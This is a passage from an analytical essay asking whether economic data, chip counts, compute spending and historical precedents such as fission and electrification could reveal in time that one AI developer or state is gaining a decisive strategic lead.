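| 2 points | 4 | 7 |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

Seven quarters are a small sample. With σ at 2 points, a one-point rise would take 16 quarters to establish instead of 13, and a three-point rise would still take about two. The calculation also assumes that analysts know what growth would have been without AI and that each quarter's noise is independent. If either assumption is wrong, establishing a rise usually takes longer.

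A rise of three percentage points would more than double US growth. Detecting it would take about seven months, allowing for two quarters of data and a month for publication. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length would grow almost fourfold in the meantime. Analysts would then know only that growth had risen, and would still have to work out whether AI was the cause and whether one developer was gaining more than the others.

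Smaller effects may end before anyone can detect them. Narayanan reported that generative AI was in use for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. If the full 0.875-point gain arrived over two years, it would add about 0.44 points to annual growth. By the formula, detecting a rise of that size takes 68 quarters (17 years), but this one would last only eight.

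### The figures for late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence of an acceleration because it is only about one standard deviation above the average for the seven quarters. Growth was about as fast a year earlier and then fell to 0.2%. It averaged 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026.

Productivity growth is just as noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% for the quarter, but BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1% over the year. For the third quarter of 2025, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported a quarterly rate of 4.9% and an annual increase of 1.9%. Extrapolating from the quarterly rates would have suggested a boom in 2025 and a slowdown in 2026, but the annual figures hardly changed.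 BLS calculated the 3.6% before BEA raised its GDP estimate, so later productivity estimates may be higher.

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. The loss of 6,000 jobs is also too small to rely on, since BLS cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs in the same release (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

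Both worlds can account for all of this:

| Figure | General-purpose world | Weapon-like world |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth of 4.3% | Companies invest in AI well before they benefit from it | The same investment supplies the leader's research |
| Productivity up 2.1% on the year | Most firms are still learning to use AI | The strongest systems work inside the company that built them |
| Unemployment of 4.0% | AI takes over tasks more often than whole jobs | Research speeds up at one developer, with little effect on other workers |

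In software development, the gains from AI may be getting lost between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If 2.8 times as much activity produces 1.3 times as many releases, each doubling of activity adds about 19% to releases. The rest of the extra code may never be released, or may be waiting for people to review, test and approve it.

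This result is evidence for slow diffusion, and it is also relevant to the dispute over research bottlenecks. If code turned into research at the rate it turned into releases, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would yield only about 1.7 times as much research, not the 2.8 times that equal weights imply. The comparison is loose, because 180% is the top of a range and a research team may need fewer approvals than a company with customers. But the study gives reason not to assume that a large rise in AI activity, at a developer or in the whole economy, brings an equal rise in results.

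### Revenue and computing prices

AI companies' revenue grows so fast that noise is much less of a problem. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue the hardest measure to game because customers have to pay. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual pace in 2026.

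Much of that acceleration came from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

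Revenue is a good early measure of diffusion, but it has a serious flaw as a sign of a weapon-like world because it counts only the AI that a company sells. If a developer moved chips from serving customers to its own research, it would report slower revenue growth just as its private advantage began to widen.

The price of renting computing power doesn't have this flaw. A company that runs more AI researchers internally uses chips it could have rented out, so its work raises the market price as much as a customer's would. Todd notes that the price had usually fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% in the four months before the article. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could do the work of about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If AI workers became as good as people, Todd argues, the price could climb toward the $50 an hour that a US office worker earns. But a chip shortage or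 a popular new coding tool would also raise the price, and the price doesn't identify the buyer.

### Job postings and usage

Job postings react sooner than payrolls, because an employer who expects AI to do a job can stop advertising it before dismissing anyone. But postings also react to interest rates and the supply of workers, and the US labor force was shrinking in 2026. Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing occupations whose work AI can do with those whose work it can't. If postings fell only in the first group, that would be decent evidence that AI was replacing workers. Analysts could use it to track AI's diffusion through the economy, but could infer little from it about any one developer's lead.

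Usage data are faster still, but headline figures can overstate how much work has changed, because they count people who try a chatbot once a week as users. Narayanan contrasted the low share of work hours with the 40% of US adults who were using generative AI. AI developers use the technology far more heavily, with three agent workdays for every human one at OpenAI. If such intense use stayed inside a few AI companies for years, research would be changing much faster than the economy. Developers would also be the first to adopt their own product in a general-purpose world, so outsiders would have to watch whether other industries followed.

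### Interest rates and Nordhaus's tests

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose a forward-looking measure in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) years before the event. A simple version of the theory is:

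real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of catastrophe

Here γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors then see a one-in-four chance that growth will be 10% instead of 2%, expected growth rises to 4% and the rate to 5%. The rate would also rise to 5% if expected growth stayed at 2% but investors saw a 2% annual risk of catastrophe.

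When they first made this argument, in early 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. One reply is that investors may be wrong, and that few can profit by correcting the market, because a bet on higher rates may take decades to pay off and the winnings would be useless if the catastrophe happens. Another reply is that people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would push rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Using their model, they interpret this as investors expecting slower growth or thinking extreme outcomes less likely.

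Even if the theory holds, interest rates do little to show whether AI is weapon-like or general-purpose, because both broad growth and fear of a war over AI would raise them. Ordinary causes also have a strong effect on rates. In late 2026, US borrowing costs were already up, and consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, which Brown thinks could give the central bank more room to raise rates. Bond traders also can't price in a lead that is kept secret. They could react within minutes to a disclosure such as METR's report on Anthropic, but observers would already have the warning from the disclosure itself.

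In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for slower and deeper signs of change. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers can replace other inputs so easily that labor no longer limits it. If the economy were nearing that point, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be rising, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

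The productivity test is easy to update and has still not been met. Annual productivity growth of 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026 is slightly below the average for the current business cycle. But because these tests need years of data to establish a trend and cover the whole economy, a developer could gain a decisive lead without triggering any of them.

### If AI can't move the economy, can it decide a war?

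The obvious objection is that such a lead is implausible. The outcome of many wars between great powers has depended on industrial production. An AI system that could design a new generation of drones could presumably also design cars and medicines, and its owner would have a huge incentive to sell that work. War is also a harder environment than business, because the enemy deceives, hides and fights back. If AI triples the amount of coding but yields only 30% more software, there is little reason to expect it to do better against an army. On this view, ordinary economic growth is good evidence that no AI system can yet overturn the balance of power.

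For one kind of advantage the objection is right. A state that means to win by building more drones and missiles needs factories, materials and trained crews. Their growth would show up in production and employment figures, probably well before the outcome was certain. A strategic effect could come before an economic one only under more specific conditions:

- The capability is small compared with the economy. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, a program that costs $30 billion a year is 0.1% of output. By the detection formula, a rise in growth of 0.1 points would take 1,296 quarters, or 324 years, to establish.
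- A small group can use it with equipment that already exists. Much of the delay in diffusion comes from thousands of organizations having to change, and an attack may require only one.
- Its owner keeps it off the market, because selling it would reveal it to rivals or because it is worth more for research.
- The contest rewards a small lead and ends quickly, so that the loser's greater industrial strength never comes into play.
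- Failed attempts cost little or stay hidden, since AI systems are still unreliable.

A cyberattack on a country's power grid could meet all five conditions, although computer networks differ and defenders can repair them. Software that finds missile submarines in existing sensor data might meet the first four but not the last, because a single missed submarine could retaliate. A shield against nuclear missiles fails the first two, because it requires building and deploying interceptors. Automated AI research meets most of the conditions while it is under way, but it yields power only through some further capability, which must also meet them.

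Ordinary growth is therefore only weak evidence against a weapon-like world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a weapon-like world the economy has a 0.7 probability of still looking ordinary when a lead becomes decisive, and that in a general-purpose world the probability at the same date is 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.74, which lowers a 20% probability of a weapon-like world to about 16%. Someone who thinks that power nearly always requires mass production would replace the 0.7 with a far lower number, perhaps 0.2, which would lower the 20% to about 5%.

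Economic data could help to check only the third condition, that the owner keeps the capability to itself. Selling AI and using it for research compete for the same chips. If a developer's revenue growth slowed while its purchases of computing power did not, governments would have reason to ask what it was using the chips for.

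## What do data centers and chip shipments reveal?

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% while growth in its computing costs rose from 64% to 77%. A developer that was moving chips from customers to its own research might produce figures like these. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they know much less about what the company uses them for.

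### Why chips are easy to count

Computing power leaves more traces than any other input to AI, while a better training method may leave none outside the company that found it. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter. A large data center needs building permits and a grid connection, satellites can photograph it, and customs agencies record servers that cross borders.

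Analysts convert different chips into *H100 equivalents* by comparing the number of operations each can perform per second with the Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how this works for OpenAI:

1. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025.
2. Epoch adjusts this for rounding, and for the chance that it includes cooling and other overhead.
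3. It assumes that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier, and uses each chip's power draw to turn gigawatts into chips.
4. The result is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

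The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, but OpenAI's estimate of a competitor's capacity may also be biased.

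Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents and was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million, so Epoch can't tell whether it or OpenAI had the most. Outsiders may not know who is leading even in chips, the most visible input.

### The scale in late 2026

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, which describes its method in *AI Chip Sales*. The investment forecast is from Goldman Sachs, as reported by Research & Development World.

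| Quantity | Estimate | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 20 million H100 equivalents sold, 16 million in operation | Chip designers' accounts, prices and analysts' reports | Most ranges for chip sales span a factor of two; the delay before chips start work varies |
| New capacity added each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after about sixfold in 2023 | The same | Growth may be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant |
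| Electricity for AI computing | Tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State | Chip numbers and power draw | A data center draws about twice as much as its chips alone |
| Largest known site | About 1.1 GW, costing $35 billion | Epoch's analysis of individual sites | The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, so the figure dates quickly |
| Investment from 2026 to 2031 | About $7.6 trillion | Forecast | Future demand and financing |

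If the total stock of chips grows as fast as the quarterly additions, it will reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's ratio of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 would have drawn about 18 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which fits the estimate of tens of gigawatts.

Company spending has grown just as fast. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's amount. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone and has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion in future computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. These totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, probably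 depending on which leases and later contracts people count.

### Why the total says little

A race for decisive advantage, a commercial boom and a bubble would all lead companies to build many data centers and buy many chips. In a race, developers want chips for research. In a boom, they need them to serve customers, and in a bubble, they buy them for customers they expect but never get. The size of the build-out therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning that it barely helps distinguish among the three.

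The chip newsletter post *Weekly* quotes a New York Times passage in which technologists interviewed by the paper compared the AI build-out with both the railroads of the 1800s and the Manhattan Project. Railroads were a general-purpose technology and the Manhattan Project built a weapon, so a build-out of this size could fit either.

In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implied roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch's estimate. The forecast's success with chips is poor evidence for the rest of the *AI 2027* scenario, because a forecast can be accurate just by extending a trend. Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 that spending by the largest cloud companies had matched an Epoch projection made that way.

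The bubble explanation is plausible too. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Epoch calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that pace.

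In the British railway boom of the 1840s and the telecom boom of the late 1990s, investors paid for far more capacity than customers needed at the time. Many lost their money, but the railway lines and fiber-optic cables remained useful. A crash in AI investment would likewise show that investors had misjudged demand or timing, but it would be weak evidence of what the technology could eventually do. It could even help a government or a rich developer build a strategic lead by letting them buy idle chips cheaply.

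Construction is also a delayed signal. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the servers it received in late 2026 mostly reflect what it expected in 2025. A company that discovered a decisive use for AI this month could redirect its existing chips long before it finished a new data center.

A weapon-like AI program might not need many of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates in *The finances of AI* that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. One percent of that memory could run 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, so a program as large as the million-researcher workforce that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined could fit within a small fraction of the world total.

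### What the chips are used for

A developer can use its chips to serve customers, to train models, or to run experiments and AI agents for its own research. The capacity devoted to research agents would be the best indicator of a weapon-like world, because automated research is the main way a small lead could grow. Training runs are less informative because companies also need better models to compete commercially. Epoch AI also found that final training runs are a small part of research and development (R&D) computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

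Consider two invented companies. In this example, all computing that isn't for internal research serves customers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Annual computing costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Share of computing for internal research | 20% | 70% |
| Chips for internal research | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
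| Cost of serving customers | $16 billion | $6 billion |
| Revenue left after that cost | 60% | 85% |

Most outsiders would see only the first three rows, which are the same for both companies. But Company B has 3.5 times as many chips for research. If labor and experiments contribute equally to research and the companies have equally good staff, B's research goes about 1.9 times as fast (√3.5). If agents on those chips also do the labor, it could go 3.5 times as fast.

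To earn the same revenue, B must earn 2.7 times as much from each chip that serves customers, which it could do with more efficient models. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, B would need an efficiency lead of only about five and a half months.

Strauss and O'Reilly propose that AI companies report how many *tokens* (the small pieces of text or other data that models process) they handle for customers, and the cost per token. US regulators already require oil and gas producers to report volumes, average prices and average production costs. With the AI companies' figures, an outsider could estimate what a developer spends on training and research by multiplying its customer tokens by the cost per token and subtracting the result from its total computing costs.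 The proposal aims to protect investors, but defense ministries could use the same figures.

Anthropic's filing doesn't report token volumes or how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. It does compare revenue with total computing expense, and that ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra notes that the expense covers more than serving customers. The ratio also wouldn't distinguish Company A from Company B, since both would report 2.

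### How real companies divide their computing

The available figures are mostly for 2024 and 2025, and they rely on press reports.

| Company and year | R&D | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Epoch AI collected the 2024 figures for OpenAI, which combine $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. For Anthropic, Epoch AI assumed that a reported $4.1 billion for training covered all its R&D computing, and inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin. An error in either the assumption or the inference would change the share.

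These figures make a high research share look less alarming. OpenAI's share was close to Company B's in 2024, when OpenAI had far fewer chips and customers, and a company with no product would use all its capacity for R&D. A falling share isn't necessarily reassuring. OpenAI's fell to about half of its capacity in 2025, but that capacity grew about 4.5-fold, so the amount used for R&D probably more than tripled. Outsiders need both the share and the total capacity of several developers to see whether one is pulling ahead of the others.

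Even a complete breakdown of computing between R&D and customers would not show how much of the R&D is done by agents. One of the few clues comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. If 1,000 researchers (an invented number) each used that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million, or 1.2% of the company's planned computing budget. The average is probably higher than the median because a few researchers use far more, but the company's costs are probably lower than list prices.

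That share could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. After seven more doublings, 1.2% of a fixed budget would exceed the whole, so either the growth must slow soon or OpenAI must find much more computing power. A published monthly figure would let outsiders see which happens, though OpenAI can stop reporting it at any time.

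Even if AI agents did more of the research, AI could still be general-purpose rather than weapon-like if rivals kept pace. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Anthropic's third-quarter figures also have an innocent explanation, so we can't tell from them whether it moved chips from customers to research. It spent about $9.9 billion on computing, including $5 billion on short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If it had no short-term capacity in the second quarter and paid one and a half times the long-term price for it in the third, its computing use would have risen by about 47%, the same as its revenue. At twice the long-term price, the rise would have been only 32%. If some of the second quarter's capacity was also short-term,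 the true increase was larger than these estimates.

### Chips that cross borders

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, but later relaxed some of them. In March 2026, Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 chip for customers in China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

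Smugglers have weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods:

- It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 in all, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected shipments. This gave about 530,000.
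- It multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and adjusted for sales that bypass them. This gave about 700,000.

The largest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch estimates at between 10% and 80%. For the same number of known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

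Trade records provide a partial check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found evidence of diverted chips in six months of government records, though it says its count is almost certainly too low.

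Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where they planned to build models on rented Nvidia servers and take the models back to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. Epoch says that renting chips abroad is generally legal, subject to restrictions on customers and uses, though OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes the practice as evasion. Epoch's total for China excludes this rented capacity.

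China also makes its own chips, and Huawei, the largest producer, discloses much less about its sales than Nvidia does. According to Epoch, known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made at home, which implies that legal imports and domestic production provided about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Including the estimate for smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone. Given the uncertainty about smuggling, the total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. An American official might therefore accept all of this evidence and judge China to be either far behind or moderately behind.

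### Concentration and stockpiling

A government that buys chips faster than it can install them might be preparing a secret program, or it might be afraid that the next round of export controls will cut off its supply. China had that second reason to stockpile chips regardless of its plans for AI, just as countries that import oil keep reserves.

Concentrated computing power is also an ambiguous sign, because having chips in one place makes both a single huge training run and ordinary commercial work easier. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, mostly because they run the largest cloud businesses. Ownership also reveals little about who is using a data center. According to Epoch AI's table of the largest sites, Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI built and owns. A satellite image would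 not show which company's software was running inside.

If a government took a large share of working chips away from paying customers and gave them to one organization, that would be stronger evidence than stockpiling, because few governments would deprive those customers without a strong reason. If China put half of its estimated 1.9 million H100 equivalents into one program, that program would have a little over half as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The country's other AI companies would probably notice the shortage within weeks.

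Even then, outsiders would have learned only what the government believed. Its leaders could be wrong about AI and race for a decisive advantage that doesn't exist. Observers who took the race as proof of a weapon-like world would then repeat the leaders' mistake.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Chip counts are a poor measure of ability because better algorithms let the same chips do more work each year. Suppose one country has a tenth as many chips as another. If the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls ninefold a year, the country with fewer chips can match the other's present output of AI work in about 13 months. If the cost falls 900-fold a year, it can do so in about four months. It still won't have caught up, because the other country will have better models by then. But if a given level of ability is enough for a dangerous cyberattack, a shortage of chips delays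 the attacker by months rather than years.

A developer can also gain a hidden lead through better algorithms. If one of two developers with equal numbers of chips privately discovers a method that is twice as efficient, it gains as much as it would from doubling its chips, without any change at its data centers. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, among other evidence, from METR's assessment.

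Fixed thresholds for training computation, which some reporting laws use, become less reliable for the same reason. If training efficiency tripled every year (an invented rate), a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 two years later, well below the level at which those laws apply.

Hardware improvements also complicate the count. Epoch reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. H100 equivalents therefore understate how quickly a potential workforce of agents is growing.

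Chips still matter for finding the algorithms, because frontier companies have many research directions to choose from and spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work. A developer with very few chips is therefore unlikely to be the first to automate AI research, though it could steal or copy the result. Chip counts are more useful for ruling out possible leaders than for showing what the remaining ones intend.

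### Signs around a data center

Outsiders might also notice changes in how a company guards and uses its data centers, but every such sign has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | How it could point to a hidden program | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much stricter security at a site | The company or government is protecting an unusually valuable model | Companies fear theft and sabotage, and data centers have provoked protests |
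| New capacity that customers can't use, although the site draws full power | Research agents have taken it | The company is training a model it will sell, or still testing the equipment |
| Power use that stays high at night, when most local customers are asleep | Research continues around the clock | Customers in other time zones use the site, or the company schedules training for quiet hours |
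| Stricter usage limits or fewer new customers | The company keeps more of its best AI for itself | Demand is growing faster than supply |

A computing shortage was a strong innocent explanation for rationing in 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic's willingness to pay high prices for short-term computing is consistent with that shortage, but also with wanting more chips for research.

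Watching one site may not separate these explanations. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to choose which jobs run on which chips across several cloud providers. The company could move research to one provider and customer workloads to another without changing its total capacity, so a site that looked suspicious might only have received work from another site. Cloud providers can see how much capacity a customer uses at their own sites, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that they may learn about its business this way. A government tracking the whole operation would need records from all the providers.

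## Did earlier technologies show in time which kind they were?

No one has yet seen AI produce a decisive advantage, so analysts can't check which signs come before one and can only test indicators on older technologies. The fifth premise of the argument for a warning gap is that those technologies offer no dependable rule for telling early whether a new one is weapon-like or general-purpose. Nuclear fission produced a weapon within seven years of its discovery. Electricity took about four decades to transform factories, and computing spread through the whole economy while governments hid some of its strategic uses. The test in each case is what a well-informed outsider could have observed, and when.

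### Fission: the papers stopped before the crucial results

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists then asked whether each split released enough new neutrons to cause a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships not to publish their results. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* that he came close to succeeding. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University delayed its papers, and leading British physicists promised to help. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The news led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

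Anyone who followed the journals that spring could therefore know that a bomb might be possible. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) calls this "common knowledge", but finds that nuclear physicists thought that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. Their view was reasonable because they imagined a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, which Weart agrees nobody was likely to build for many years, if ever.

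Three results from 1940 turned the atomic bomb from a remote possibility into a weapon that might be built during the war. Their discoverers withheld all three, so the public literature ended just before them. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it was possible to isolate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for an explosion. In the US, Louis Turner predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could also sustain a chain reaction. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and were short of the alternative, deuterium, throughout the war.

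### What Georgy Flerov inferred from missing papers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium splits spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a later Soviet account that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way.

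Flerov could learn from the silence because he knew how much physicists had been publishing and what kind of result should have drawn replies. But the silence was weaker evidence than his success suggests. The physicist Gregory Breit organized the censorship of American fission papers in mid-1940 without any government participation, while the official US uranium committee was almost inactive. A reader who inferred a huge American bomb program from the silence in autumn 1940 would have been wrong, though the same inference was right by 1942. The missing papers showed that some physicists considered the subject dangerous, but not how far anyone had got.

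The same sign would be less useful for AI. Academic physicists in 1940 had no commercial reason to stop publishing, but AI companies do.

Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's letter. In February 1941, V.A. Maslov argued from published research that a chain reaction was feasible and that the country should organize work on its military use (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that soon after the German invasion that June, Soviet spies reported massive British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. The earliest reports may have concerned mainly Britain, since *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* (1944) dates important information about the start of American work to 1942 and 1943.

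On September 28, 1942, 19 months after Maslov's letter, the Soviet State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Both scientists and spies had pressed for this, and nobody can now separate the effect of Flerov's letter from that of the spies' reports.

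Physical evidence was either ambiguous or late. In August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard had helped write, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. A bomb program would explain this, but so would stockpiling raw materials for war, and Germany never came close to a bomb. The American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were much stronger evidence, but most of their construction took place from 1943 onward, and most of the workers didn't know what the plants were for.

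The Soviet Union had too little time to respond to the warning it received. The US bombed Hiroshima two years and ten months after the decree, and the first Soviet test came six years and eleven months after it. The Soviet project began small, in the middle of a war for survival, and its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support after it had started. This is evidence for the sixth premise, that useful responses take longer to prepare than the warning allows. But the US could not override the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, so even that weapon did not give the US a decisive strategic advantage.

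The US, in turn, had trouble following the Soviet program. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British intelligence tracked the German scientists the Soviets recruited. What they learned encouraged the US Air Force to start monitoring for a test two years before anyone expected one. The monitoring system detected the August 1949 test, which Holloway thinks might otherwise have stayed secret (*New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*). This evidence was reliable but gave no advance warning, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

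The US had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before its first test in August 1953, and two leading American physicists disagreed about its progress. Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that the early American designs the Soviets had stolen would lead them to the same dead end the Americans had reached. Edward Teller replied that the Soviets might be well ahead. Holloway reports that Russian documents opened after the Cold War, some 40 years later, showed Bethe was right about the stolen designs.

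### Why nobody could date electricity's effect

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread widely without raising measured productivity. The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 that factories had gone through a similar delay with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The later figures come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

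| Year | Share of US factories' mechanical power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Over the next ten years it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

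At first, factories often kept their steam-era buildings and used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. This changed little about how people worked. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Owners were slow to rebuild because their old factories still made money.

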